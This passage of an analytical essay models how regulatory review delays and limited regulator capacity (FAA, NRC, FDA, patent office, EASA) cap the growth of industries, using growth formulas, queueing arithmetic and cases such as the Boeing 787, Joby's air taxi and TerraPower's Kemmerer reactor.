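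The remaining work took longer than that. Joby first switched on an aircraft built for the FAA's own flight tests 20 months after the rules were final, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025). At the time, it expected those tests to begin in 2026. The company now plans pilot training for the FAA and more flights of its own in the first half of 2027, before the FAA's tests start, according to Ryan's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026). It has given no date for the certificate.

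The 64 months overlapped with development that Joby had not finished, so they cannot simply be added to the approval delay. The aircraft would not have been ready in 2020 even with perfect rules. But uncertainty about the rules may also have led Joby to postpone building test aircraft that a late rule change could have made useless. The added time is somewhere between zero and 64 months, and the dates alone cannot narrow that range much.

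Larger manufacturers face the same problem on a smaller scale. The FAA had to write special conditions for the 777X's folding wingtips, and the FAA (2011) was still amending special conditions for the 787 seven weeks before it approved the aircraft. NuScale's wait came after the technical review, because the NRC certifies a reactor design by writing it into federal regulations, which took another 29 months. The delay mattered less in practice than its length suggests, because NuScale received a standard design approval in September 2020 that a power company could have cited in a licence application in the meantime.

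### Construction

Most reactor construction happens after approval, whereas an aircraft maker has to build several aircraft before it can get approval. TerraPower (2026) announced the official start of construction at Kemmerer on 23 April, seven weeks after the commissioners' vote. If the plant opens in 2031, construction will have taken about five years, more than twice as long as the wait for the permit.

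Some work on the site continued during that wait. Wyoming had approved the parts of the project outside the NRC's jurisdiction in January 2025, and a 167-foot building for testing components and handling sodium was already going up when the permit arrived. Since then the schedule has depended on ordinary construction problems. The lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project in September 2026, and TerraPower will seek new bids for the contract (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). TerraPower says it will still open the plant in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026).

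NuScale's experience shows that factors other than approval may hold a design back. Nobody has built its first design, nearly four years after the NRC certified it. NuScale's first American customer, a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, cancelled its planned plant in November 2023 after costs rose and too few towns signed up for the power.

### How often does the delay recur?

The FAA approved Boeing's 777 in April 1995 and its next all-new airliner, the 787, more than 16 years later. It has not approved another all-new Boeing airliner in the 15 years since. The 787 took eight years and five months to go from application to approval, about half the time between the two approvals. Flight testing took 20 months, or a tenth of that time.

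Certification therefore did not determine how often Boeing produced new designs. The company could have started the 787 years earlier if it had expected enough sales. Certification might still indirectly reduce the number of new programmes manufacturers launch, because an expensive approval makes each one harder to justify. A timeline of approvals would not show this effect.

Versions of an existing design arrive much faster, because work on one can begin before the regulator has approved the last. Boeing applied for approval of the longer 787-9 on 5 July 2009 according to one FAA notice, or on 28 May according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* for its side-facing seats. On either date, the original 787-8 had not yet flown and was more than two years from approval. The 787-9's approval delay was about five years, but the FAA approved it in June 2014, only 34 months after the 787-8.

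NuScale overlapped its designs even more closely. It announced the higher power in 2020 and applied for approval of the 77-megawatt version about three weeks before the NRC certified the 50-megawatt one. The two final approvals came 28 months apart, almost exactly the length of the second review.

The other companies are doing the same. Joby Aviation's *Shareholder Letter Q3 2025* (2025) reports ground tests of a hybrid aircraft for military use, while its air taxi still lacked a certificate. TerraPower's licensing plans include a report on a two-reactor version of Natrium, and British regulators began assessing the design in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026). That is about five years before the first plant is due to operate.

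Overlap shortens the cycle in the generation formula from T + d to T + d − o, where d now counts only the added time and o is how long the two generations overlap. But it also gives the successor's designers less to learn from. When Boeing applied to certify the 787-9, it had no flight data or airline reports from the 787-8. Such a gap could matter a great deal for a new kind of engine or reactor, though it matters little for a longer fuselage.

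A company can lose some of that learning and still grow as fast. Suppose a full cycle takes 60 months and doubles output, and overlap cuts the interval to 34 months, as it did for the 787-9. Each generation then has to multiply output by only about 1.5 to give the same growth rate. If starting early loses so much experience that a generation falls short of that, the company would grow faster by waiting for the predecessor.

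Companies also have to wait for new rules less often than they have to go through review. The FAA's criteria for Joby will cover later models the company adds to the same type certificate, as long as the criteria still suit the changed aircraft. A second air taxi of similar design could then skip most of the 64 months, although a competitor's aircraft with a different configuration might not.

### The generation formula with observed times

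We can now apply the generation formula, g = ln R / (T + d), to the 787 and Kemmerer. For the 787, a generation is the 8.6 years from application to first passenger flight, and the added time is the 1.7 years of flight testing. For Kemmerer, a generation is the period of about 10.5 years from October 2020, when the US Department of Energy selected the project for funding, to operation in 2031. The added time is the two years between filing and permit, assuming the operating licence arrives before the plant is finished.

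Both calculations assume that each generation doubles output (R = 2) and that the next begins when the previous one enters service. The lower two rows show the same added time if AI and robots cut all the other work to one year.

| Case | Growth rate with added time as observed | Growth rate with added time halved | Growth rate with no added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 787, other work 6.9 years | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
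| Kemmerer, other work 8.5 years | 0.066 | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| 787, other work cut to 1 year | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Kemmerer, other work cut to 1 year | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

At today's speeds, removing the approval time would raise the growth rate by about a quarter in both cases, and halving it would raise the rate by about a tenth. If the other work were cut to one year, removing the approval time would multiply the growth rate by 2.7 for the aircraft and 3 for the reactor, because approval would then take up about two thirds of the cycle.

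A doubling per generation is a generous assumption for aircraft. According to the FAA's announcement, the 787 uses 20 percent less fuel than similar-sized aircraft, so it carries passengers 1.25 times as far on each unit of fuel. With R at 1.25, the 787's growth rate would be 0.026 with approval and 0.032 without it. The proportional gain from removing approval is the same as with a doubling, because R affects every column of the table equally.

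The fast cases may understate the problem, because much of the approval process now happens while engineers are doing other work. TerraPower talked to the NRC for about two years before filing, and Boeing settled its special conditions while designing and building the 787. If design took weeks, these steps would add more time to the cycle even if the regulator worked as fast as before. For an aircraft as novel as Joby's, with one year of other work and 64 months of waiting for rules, the cycle would last 6.3 years and growth would be 0.11, not counting any review or flight tests. Later models using the same rules would avoid that wait.

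## When does limited review capacity cap growth?

The growth rates calculated so far assume that approval takes the same time no matter how many companies apply, which is true only while the regulator can keep up. If applications grow faster than approval capacity, they eventually exceed it, and from then on approvals can grow no faster than capacity. Output may still grow faster than approvals, depending on how much production each approval allows.

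### The date when applications overtake capacity

Suppose companies file N e^(gt) applications a year and the regulator can decide C e^(ct). Here g and c are the two growth rates, g is the larger, and the regulator starts with capacity to spare, so C exceeds N. Applications reach capacity when

N e^(gt) = C e^(ct)

Dividing both sides by N e^(ct) gives e^((g − c)t) = C/N. Taking logarithms gives the date:

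t = ln(C/N) / (g − c)

Until this date, the regulator decides every application companies file, and approvals grow at the rate g. After that, it decides C e^(ct) applications a year, so approvals grow only at the rate c if the share it approves stays the same.

Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications in year 0 and could decide 120. Applications grow by 50 percent a year and capacity by 5 percent, so g is 0.41 and c is 0.05 in continuous terms. The formula gives a date only half a year away. The table shows the results year by year, assuming that the regulator takes cases in order and no company withdraws. Both waits exclude the time for the review itself.

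| Year | Applications filed | Capacity | Backlog at end of year | Wait of the cases then being decided (years) | Wait ahead of a new applicant (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 150 | 126 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 225 | 132 | 117 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 338 | 139 | 315 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 506 | 146 | 676 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 759 | 153 | 1,282 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 1,139 | 161 | 2,260 | 2.7 | 10.5 |

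Applications rise more than elevenfold in six years, while decisions rise by 61 percent. The last two columns differ because the cases being decided at the end of year 6 joined the queue early in year 4, when it was much shorter. A company that files at the end of year 6 will wait almost four times as long as those cases did. A regulator that publishes the average wait for completed cases therefore understates how long new applicants will wait. The faster applications are growing, the larger the understatement is.

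### How a lengthening wait slows growth

A fixed delay outside the growth loop has only a level effect, but a capacity limit makes the delay lengthen. Suppose the wait starts at d years and lengthens by b years every year. The products in use at time t are then those whose makers applied by t − d − bt, and their number is proportional to

e^(g(t − d − bt)) = e^(−gd) × e^(g(1 − b)t)

The number in use now grows at g(1 − b) instead of g. If b is 0, the delay is fixed again and growth continues at g. If applications double every year and the wait lengthens by six months a year, the number in use doubles every two years. If the wait lengthens by a full year every year, growth stops.

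In a queue that takes cases in order, b depends on how far applications have outrun capacity. Liu and Whitt (2014), in *Many-server heavy-traffic limit for queues with time-varying parameters*, studied systems that alternate between spare capacity and overload, such as hospital emergency rooms. They treated the customers as a continuous fluid and proved that the approximation becomes exact as the system grows. If nobody gives up waiting, their equation for an overloaded queue reduces to

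b = 1 − (capacity now) / (rate of applications when the case now at the head of the queue joined)

At the end of year 6 in the example, capacity is 161 and the case at the head of the queue dates from year 4, when companies filed 506 applications, so b is about 0.68. Over time, b approaches 1 − c/g, which is 0.88 here, and g(1 − b) approaches c. The lengthening wait and the cap on approvals therefore reflect the same limit.

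This b measures how fast the wait grows for cases as they reach a decision. The wait facing new applicants grows faster. At the small agency described at the start, with forty applications and twenty decisions a year, b is 0.5, but new applicants' waits grow by a full year every year. Withdrawals would slow the growth of both waits, because each company that gives up shortens the wait for those behind it, but they would not raise the number of decisions.

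All of this takes the growth of applications as given. If the approvals are inside the growth loop, capped approvals also slow the industry that files the applications. The delay equation for continuous reinvestment, g = A e^(−gd), shows where this leads. The wait lengthens until it has pulled the industry's growth down to c, which happens when

d = ln(A/c) / c

If an industry could otherwise double every year (A = 0.69) but its regulator's capacity grew at 5 percent a year, the wait for approval would grow to about 52 years. Companies would stop building for the queue long before the wait grew that long, but the capital in use would still grow at only 5 percent a year. If the regulator's capacity grew at 30 percent a year, the wait would settle at 2.8 years, and the industry would just reach the usual threshold for explosive growth.

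### Waits before applications reach capacity

In the example, nobody waits until applications exceed capacity. In practice, queues form earlier, because applications arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, applications that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. The average time an application spends in the system, including its review, is then

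1 / (capacity − applications)

in years, if both are numbers per year. With capacity for 120 applications a year, a review takes three days on average. Applicants get an answer after 6 days on average if companies file 60 applications a year, and after 18 days if they file 100. At 114 applications the average is two months, and at 119 it is a year. The last five applications add ten months, while the forty between 60 and 100 add only 12 days.

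Waits rise this steeply because a reviewer can't save the free hours of a quiet month for a busy one. The less spare capacity there is, the longer it takes to clear the backlog from a busy spell.

The formula uses the difference between capacity and applications, not their ratio. An agency that could decide 1,200 applications a year and receives 1,180 has the same 18-day average as one that could decide 120 and receives 100. A large regulator can therefore use a much larger share of its capacity than one that handles only a few applications a year, with the same average.

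These averages apply only if the rate of applications stays steady for long enough, and fast growth doesn't allow that. If applications grow at 3 percent a year and capacity at 1 percent, applications take about five years to rise from 90 percent of capacity to 100 percent. In that time, the regulator can see waits lengthening and hire more people. At the growth rates in the table, the same rise takes three and a half months. The queue would have little time to build up before applications reached capacity, and the regulator would have little time to respond.

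### What determines capacity?

Approval capacity is the product of the number of reviewers and the hours each spends on reviews in a year, divided by the hours an application takes:

capacity = reviewers × hours worked / hours per application

The growth rate of capacity, c, is therefore the growth in reviewers, plus the growth in hours worked, minus the growth in hours per application.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes figures for all three. Patent examiners work through technical applications one by one, much as product regulators do, although a patent is not permission to sell a product. The office had 8,599 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024, excluding design patent examiners, and they spent 72.9 percent of their time examining, according to USPTO's *Patent Stats* (2025). They have an average of 20 hours per application, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025),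 a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. At 2,080 paid hours each, they can examine about 650,000 applications a year. This is close to the plan in USPTO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026), which forecasts 630,000 applications that year and enough work from examiners to complete 673,000.

The number of reviewers depends as much on keeping staff as on hiring them. From 2015 to 2024, the patent office hired 4,842 examiners and lost 4,586. Of those it hired in 2023, 39 percent left within a year. New reviewers are also slower. According to GAO, a junior examiner may get 30.2 hours for an application about fishing lures, more than twice what the most senior examiners get. Hiring therefore raises the average hours per application at first, and adds its full capacity only as the new staff gain experience.

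AI might make experienced reviewers harder to find. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people become able to check difficult work by first doing simpler work, so automating the simpler work means fewer people will later be able to check the difficult work. If this happened in regulatory review, the number of qualified reviewers could shrink just as applications increased. A regulator could avoid this by continuing to give junior reviewers cases as training, though this would slow reviews somewhat.

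Examiners' working hours offer little room for growth in capacity. The share of their time that patent examiners spend examining has barely changed since 2015, when it was 73.1 percent. Giving up all leave, training and meetings would produce a one-time increase in capacity of 37 percent. Overtime can add to this, and the patent office uses it to match output to demand, but the number of hours in a week limits overtime too.

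The hours per application can change much more, in either direction. The same examiner might get 16.6 hours for the fishing lures and 27.7 for a satellite communications application. Examiners must compare each invention with earlier ones, and the number of American patents rose from just under 9 million at the start of 2015 to more than 12 million by 2024. Examiners told GAO that applications had also become more complex and that they often lacked time for a thorough search. So hours per application would tend to rise if quality stayed the same and tools did not improve. A regulator can cut the hours by checking less, but this raises only nominal capacity and makes each decision less reliable.

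The patent office's forecast shows how sensitive waits are to small differences in capacity. The office expects new applications to grow by about 2 percent a year. If it adds 899 examining positions by 2031, an increase of 8 percent, it expects the average wait for a first response to fall from 18.1 months in 2027 to 12.7 months in 2031. Without those positions, it expects the wait to reach 22.4 months. The wait lengthens by 1.9 months in the final year of this second forecast, so b is about 0.16.

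The formula also shows what different reforms can do. The table lists the main ones by the part of it they change.

| Reform | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Higher user fees, which are charges on applicants or licence holders that pay for the regulator's work | Reviewers |
| Delegation, in which qualified people or firms outside the regulator make some findings of compliance for it | Reviewers, by adding people from outside |
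| Overtime | Hours worked |
| AI tools for reviewers | Hours per application |
| Reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment | Hours per application |
| Certification by analysis, in which validated calculation or simulation replaces a physical test | Mainly the approval delay; checking the simulation may add review hours |
| Putting some applications first | The order of decisions, not their number |

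### What is a one-off improvement worth?

Suppose a new tool or procedure multiplies capacity by k once, after which capacity grows at the same rate as before. Replacing C with kC in the formula for the date moves it back by

ln k / (g − c)

years. The table gives this postponement for several improvements, at three combinations of growth rates.

| One-off improvement | g = 0.03, c = 0.01 | 50 and 5 percent a year, as in the example | g = 0.69, c = 0.05 |
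|---|---|---|---|
| 11 percent fewer hours per application | 5.8 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| Capacity doubles | 35 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 60 percent fewer hours per application | 46 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| Capacity rises tenfold | 115 years | 6.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Capacity rises a hundredfold | 230 years | 12.9 years | 7.2 years |

A tenfold increase in review capacity would be enough for a century at ordinary growth rates, but for less than four years if applications doubled every year.

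The smaller savings come from actual reactor reviews. The NRC reports that it finished its safety review of TerraPower's Kemmerer plant 11 percent under budget. The American Nuclear Society reports that the agency used about 60 percent fewer resources than expected on Hermes 2, a Kairos Power test reactor project, because it could draw on its review of the first Hermes reactor. Both savings are relative to the agency's own estimates, so they don't show how much faster it has become.

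An improvement that arrives late has less effect. In the example, tenfold capacity in year 7 would let the regulator decide 1,688 applications, but companies would file 1,709 that year, so the backlog of 2,260 would not shrink. The improvement would still be worth having because the regulator would approve ten times as many products every year from then on. But this is a level effect, and approvals would again grow at only 5 percent.

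Review capacity has to keep growing as fast as applications to avoid the cap altogether. If applications double every year, then each year either the number of reviewers has to double or the hours per application have to halve.

Experience with similar designs might provide a continuing improvement of this kind. Suppose the hours per application fall by 20 percent each time the total number of past approvals doubles. If total review hours grow at 5 percent a year, approvals can then grow at 7.4 percent a year. For approvals to double every year with the same growth in hours, each doubling of past approvals would have to cut the hours per application by about 47 percent. A regulator might manage that for a while with near-identical applications, but it seems very unlikely for new designs.

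### From capped approvals to capped output

Several economists have argued that growth depends on how fast people can evaluate ideas. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman argued that the ultimate limit to growth is the ability to process new ideas, not to produce them. Catalini and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI. The cost of generating work falls with the cost of computing, while the cost of checking it depends on human time, so they expect the gap between the two to widen. They conclude that society's capacity to verify work sets a strict limit on the economic value it can realise.

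For regulated products, the step from capped approvals to capped output needs more care. Output is the number of approved designs in production, multiplied by the copies made of each and the value of each copy, so its growth rate is a sum:

growth of output = growth in approved designs + growth in copies per design + growth in value per copy

A capacity limit on design approvals caps the first term at c. If c is 0.05, output can still double every year as long as the other two terms add up to 0.64.

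Copying an approved design is the easiest way to do this, since the copies need no further design approval. One check of a design covers much of what matters about a million identical machines made from it. Catalini and colleagues' cap applies best to work where each piece is different and needs its own check, such as legal advice or custom software.

Copying works less well for products that people want only in limited numbers. Once hospitals have enough scanners, for example, more copies are worth little, and the fall in value per copy offsets the growth in the number of copies. Copying works best for machines that make other machines, because an expanding industry keeps needing more of them.

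Companies can also combine several improvements in one application. Suppose each review takes a fixed number of hours plus some hours for each improvement. Combining improvements spreads the fixed hours over more of them. If the fixed hours are half the review time for a single-improvement application, combining can at most double the number of improvements approved per hour of review. This is another one-off gain, which would offset about a year of growth in applications if they would otherwise double annually.

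A larger design step helps more if it adds value without adding review work. If each year's designs were about 1.9 times as valuable as the last year's and took no longer to review, output could double every year with capacity growing at 5 percent and no growth in copies per design. But more ambitious designs usually have more for a reviewer to check. Some patent examiners told GAO that applications can combine so many technologies that no single examiner knows them all.

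The regulator could also select the best applications to review. If companies propose 1,000 designs and the regulator can review only 100, the loss is small as long as those 100 contain most of the value. The economist Charles Jones treats new ideas as draws from a probability distribution and assumes that people can evaluate only a limited number of them. In such a model, the gain from selection depends on how much better the best draws are than the rest.

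Suppose the share of designs worth more than x is proportional to x^(−α). A lower α means that a few exceptional designs account for more of the value. If the regulator always reviews the most valuable designs, the average value of an approved design grows at (g − c)/α, which is 0.32 a year for α = 2, g = 0.69 and c = 0.05. The number of approved designs also grows at 0.05 a year, so output grows at 0.37, about half as fast as with unlimited capacity but above the threshold for explosive growth.

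If exceptional designs are much rarer, as with an exponential distribution, the average value of the selected designs rises by the same amount every year instead of the same percentage. Selection therefore adds less and less to growth. At these growth rates, the average would be rising by 9 percent a year after ten years and by less than 5 percent after twenty.

Selection also requires knowing which designs are best before the regulator reviews them. Companies could rank their own designs and hold back the weaker ones, but ranking takes work too. If ranking needs the same scarce experts as the review, designs will just wait at the companies instead of at the regulator.

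### When every site or unit needs approval

If the regulator has to approve every unit, companies can no longer avoid the limit by copying designs. The cap then applies to designs and copies together, so output growth is at most c plus the growth in value per unit. Where each approval covers a site, the unit is the site, so companies can still get more value from each approval by building larger plants.

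American reactors show how much work site-by-site approval can involve. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2025) gives the NRC's staff hours for eight projects that received combined licences for 14 large reactors. Each project took between 31,000 and 157,000 staff hours, plus 8,000 to 65,000 contractor hours. If each person reviewed for 1,500 hours a year, 1,000 reviewers could complete between 10 and 48 such projects a year. An industry that started with ten projects a year and doubled annually would file 320 in its fifth year of growth. Even at 31,000 hours per project, reviewing them in a year would take about 6,600 people, not counting contractors.

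Repeat projects need not take this long. Bowen and Ponangi propose replacing the full environmental impact statement with a shorter assessment when a company builds the same reactor again at the same site, or builds at the site of an operating reactor or a retiring coal plant. The record supports this, since NRC staff found no large adverse environmental impact in any of the eight projects, and no environmentally preferable alternative that met the need for power. But environmental work took only 16 to 38 percent of staff hours in the three projects with separate figures. Eliminating it would multiply capacity by at most 1.6, which would postpone the cap by about nine months if applications double every year. Site approvals could keep up with growth that fast only if one decision covered many sites.

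Each aircraft needs its own approval too, but the FAA can let the manufacturer issue it. The agency took over the final checks on every new Boeing 737 Max in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and on every new 787 in 2022, because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that their findings were similar and that the agency returned the work on both models to Boeing in July 2026. The FAA still oversees the factories, and expects its inspectors to have more time to look for defects earlier in production.

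This kind of delegation changes what c depends on. If FAA inspectors check every aircraft, output can grow only as fast as the FAA's capacity to inspect. If Boeing's own staff check them, the company can add inspectors as it adds production lines, and the remaining limit is how much production the FAA will trust it with. The FAA set an explicit limit for the 737 Max after a panel blew off one of the jets in January 2024. It capped production at 38 a month, regardless of how quickly Boeing could issue certificates, and had raised the cap to 47 by summer 2026.

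## Does regulators' capacity grow with the number of applications?

Fees only loosely link a regulator's capacity to its workload, even though each new applicant brings money for more reviewers. The FDA and the NRC collect most of their fees from products and plants they have already approved, and they need Congress's permission to spend the money. The best-documented regulators have mostly grown by a few percent a year, and the FDA's drug programme has recently collected more money than it could use to hire staff.

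### From a fee to a working reviewer

A fee adds capacity only after the regulator has charged it, obtained authority to spend it, hired someone, trained them and let them work alone. The table gives a delay or limit for each step. The FDA examples come from the FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* and from Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025), a review by an FDA contractor. Years for American agencies are fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

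| Step | Delay or limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | The regulator sets fees in advance from a forecast | The FDA forecasts its workload in April, publishes fees around August and starts collecting them in October |
| Spending authority | The legislature must release the money | The FDA still cannot spend $78.9 million of drug fees that it collected between 1998 and 2009 |
| Hiring | Candidates are scarce and recruitment is slow | The FDA made 24 of the 82 hires it had planned for new drug-review posts in 2025 |
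| Training | New reviewers work slowly | Junior patent examiners get extra hours for each case |
| Independent work | Reviewers have other duties | Direct review took 38 percent of the hours that the FDA's main drug centre spent on its drug programme in 2024 |

Suppose a regulator always completes these steps but takes three years, so its capacity today matches the number of applications companies filed three years ago. If applications double every year, it can decide only an eighth of the number companies now file. But its capacity also doubles every year, so the wait in the queue levels off at three years. If fees eventually raise capacity in line with applications, limited capacity therefore delays decisions by a fixed time.

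A constant three-year wait is much better than one that lengthens forever, but it still slows growth if the approvals are inside the growth loop. In that case, the delay equation implies that growth falls from 0.69 to 0.29 a year, not counting the time the review itself takes. A regulator that forecast the surge and hired early could shorten the wait.

### Drug fees in the United States

Before the 1990s, the FDA sometimes lacked the staff to review medical products on time. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) let it charge drug companies fees in return for committing to review deadlines. Congress has renewed the law every five years since. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992, while the median approval now takes 12 months for standard drugs and 8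 for priority ones.

The Chamber, a business lobby, calls this a direct result of the law. Its figures don't establish that, because they compare an average with medians and because the money came with deadlines that could have shortened reviews on their own.

The fees have paid for a larger programme. The FDA collected $118 million in 1998 and $1.46 billion in 2025. Adjusted for consumer prices, the sum of the fees and the minimum public money the FDA must spend on drug review roughly tripled over those 27 years, growing by about 4.4 percent a year. Staff numbers probably grew more slowly, since pay tends to rise faster than prices. In 2025 the average cost of an employee in the programme rose by 4.1 percent.

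More applications do not automatically bring the FDA more money. The agency sets a revenue target for the whole year and plans to raise 80 percent of it from annual fees on approved products and 20 percent from application fees. To set the application fee, it divides that 20 percent by the number of applications it expects. The target for 2026 was $1.556 billion, and the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.68 million, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The FDA therefore expected the equivalent of about 66 full fees. If it had expected twice as many with the same target, it would have halved the fee.

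If more applications arrive than the FDA forecast, it collects more in fees that year. But the surplus may go into reserves, and the law requires the agency to reduce later fees once its reserves could fund more than 14 weeks of operations.

### The workload adjustment

The FDA's revenue target rises with the amount of work only through a workload adjustment. The first two versions of the law had no such adjustment, and the FDA began using one in 2003. Under the current method, which dates from 2021, the FDA forecasts how many submissions of each type it will receive and multiplies them by the average staff hours each type took over the past three years. It compares the staff this would require with the staff it has or expects to hire. Managers then reduce the number of extra posts if the increase looks temporary or if they doubt they could fill them. The FDA adds the cost of the remaining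 posts to its revenue target.

Eastern Research Group found that the forecasts of staff needed were within 10 percent of the actual figure every year. But managers cut most of the estimates heavily, as the table shows for the two centres that review drugs and biological products.

| Year | Extra posts the formula called for | Extra posts after managers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 328 | 42 |
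| 2022 | 235 | 85 |
| 2023 | 160 | 37 |
| 2024 | 114 | 72 |

The annual estimates overlap, because a post that the FDA leaves out one year may reappear the next. They still show that the FDA's ability to hire limited its growth more than the forecast did. Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing* reported in 2022 that the number of new staff the FDA calculated it needed still looked largely unattainable.

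One of the managers' rules matters particularly for fast growth. The FDA's main drug centre will not plan to add more posts in a year than its largest net gain in staff in any of the previous five years. If that gain was 100 people, the centre plans to add at most 100 posts, however many applications it expects. A staff that grows by the same number every year grows by a smaller percentage each year. The centre could exceed its previous largest gain with posts that Congress funds separately, but not through the workload adjustment.

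### Money without reviewers

When Congress renewed the law in 2022, it funded 352 additional posts over five years. The FDA made 151 of those hires in 2023 and 100 in 2024, but fell far short in 2025. The programme's full-time-equivalent staff still rose by 2.8 percent in 2025, from 5,013 to 5,151, but that figure counts work over the whole year, so it only partly reflects departures during the year. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. For comparison, the whole FDA had 18,729 full-time-equivalent staff in 2023.

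For 2026, the FDA planned to collect 7 percent more in drug fees than in 2025 but to spend 6 percent less fee money on payroll. It projected that its available reserves would reach $522 million by the end of the year, about $94 million above the legal maximum for 2027. The agency expected to lower its fees as a result, and the application fee for 2027 is 1.7 percent lower than for 2026. The lower fees return to companies some of the money that could have paid for reviewers.

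The FDA can spend drug fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of ordinary public funding on drug review. That minimum is $303 million in 2027 and rises with consumer prices. If funding from Congress doesn't keep up, the FDA may have to cut other work to meet the minimum.

Fee reserves help reviews continue when Congress provides no money. The federal shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, and the FDA entered it with enough available drug-fee reserves for about eleven and a half weeks. The agency kept reviewing pending applications but could not accept new ones that required a fee until the shutdown ended.

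### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's authority to collect drug fees expires on 30 September 2027. The agency must send Congress its proposal for the next five years by 15 January, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The August 2026 draft would limit the workload adjustment, reduce the maximum reserve and cut base revenue by $48.3 million, about 3 percent. It includes $7.8 million for net additional posts, enough for about 33 people at 2025 average pay and benefits.

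The draft would also set aside money to return staffing to its 2025 level. If the FDA did no more than that by 2032, its drug-review staff would not have grown in seven years. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the deal as the first in thirty years to cost less and include less hiring than the one before it.

Congress could still change the terms or miss the deadline, though RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior FDA official did not expect November's congressional elections to affect the renewal. But a regulator that has to renegotiate its main source of income every five years can't promise a new reviewer much beyond the end of the current deal.

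### Reactor fees in the United States

The NRC's budget determines its fees. Congress decides how much the agency may spend, and the law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of that from fees, apart from certain excluded costs. Its 2026 budget is $971.5 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*, $152.6 million of this is excluded. The NRC expects to raise $188.2 million from fees for specific services and $630.6 million from annual fees on licence holders.

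The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) earns more in service fees when it gets more applications, because after a free introductory meeting it bills applicants for every hour its staff spend on their case. But it collects only enough to cover a fixed budget, so extra income from applicants mainly lets it charge existing licence holders less. It can't use the money to hire more reviewers unless Congress also raises its budget.

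The NRC's 2026 budget is 2.9 percent larger than the previous year's, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*, while the standard hourly rate rose by 6 percent, from $318 to $337. If the rate reflects what an hour of work costs the agency, the 2026 budget pays for about 3 percent fewer hours.

The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to encourage advanced reactors, made applications cheaper. Companies applying to build such reactors have paid a reduced hourly rate for certain work since October 2025, initially $148 and now $154. For companies still preparing an application, the discount ends in September 2030, according to POWER. Under the June 2026 fee rule, applicants also learn in advance the most they could have to pay.

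Lower fees may encourage more applications, but they weaken the link between applications and capacity. A review that took 31,000 staff hours, the fewest for any of the eight combined-licence projects described earlier, would bring in $10.4 million at the standard rate and $4.8 million at the reduced one. According to the NRC (2026), fees do not recover the costs left out of the reduced rate, so public funding has to cover them. Each new advanced reactor application therefore increases the amount the NRC needs from taxpayers.

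The Act also directed the NRC to strengthen its workforce. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) counted 30 of 36 required actions as complete by the end of November 2025. But the Act's requirements include things like a new mission statement, so this count is weak evidence about the number of reviewers.

Applications could grow much faster than demand for nuclear power. In the American Nuclear Society's *Matt Wald on nuclear power* (2025), Wald, an energy analyst, argues that licensing must become many times faster, especially for reactors of 1 to 300 megawatts, each of which still needs its own licence. Supplying 1,000 megawatts from 10-megawatt reactors instead of one large plant would require 100 licences.

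### Aviation regulators with and without fees

The FAA relies mainly on taxes, and more applications for type certificates do not bring it more money. It cannot introduce new user fees without specific permission from Congress, according to AVweb's *GAO Criticizes FAA Designee Program*. Its European counterpart, EASA, expects €171 million of its €259 million budget for 2026 to come from fees and charges, and €45 million from an EU subsidy, according to its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026).

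A regulator's fee income can grow much faster than its staff, as EASA's budget shows. The agency expects 22 percent more from fees than it did for 2025, but its authorised posts rise by only 2 percent, from 685 to 700. The EU budget fixes the number of these posts, so EASA cannot add more just because its fee income rises. The increase is entirely in the two most junior administrator grades, which suggests that many of the new staff will need training before they can lead a certification.

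Some of the new money will probably pay for work EASA already does. In 2024 it spent about €31 million more than it received. ERA's *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026* describes a proposed reform meant to make revenue cover all the agency's costs. A fee increase that closes a deficit may save existing reviewers' jobs, but it doesn't add capacity.

Fee funding still gives EASA an advantage if applications surge. It could at least point to its income when asking for more posts, whereas the FAA would have to compete with other public spending. The FAA has instead relied on industry employees.

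### Delegation

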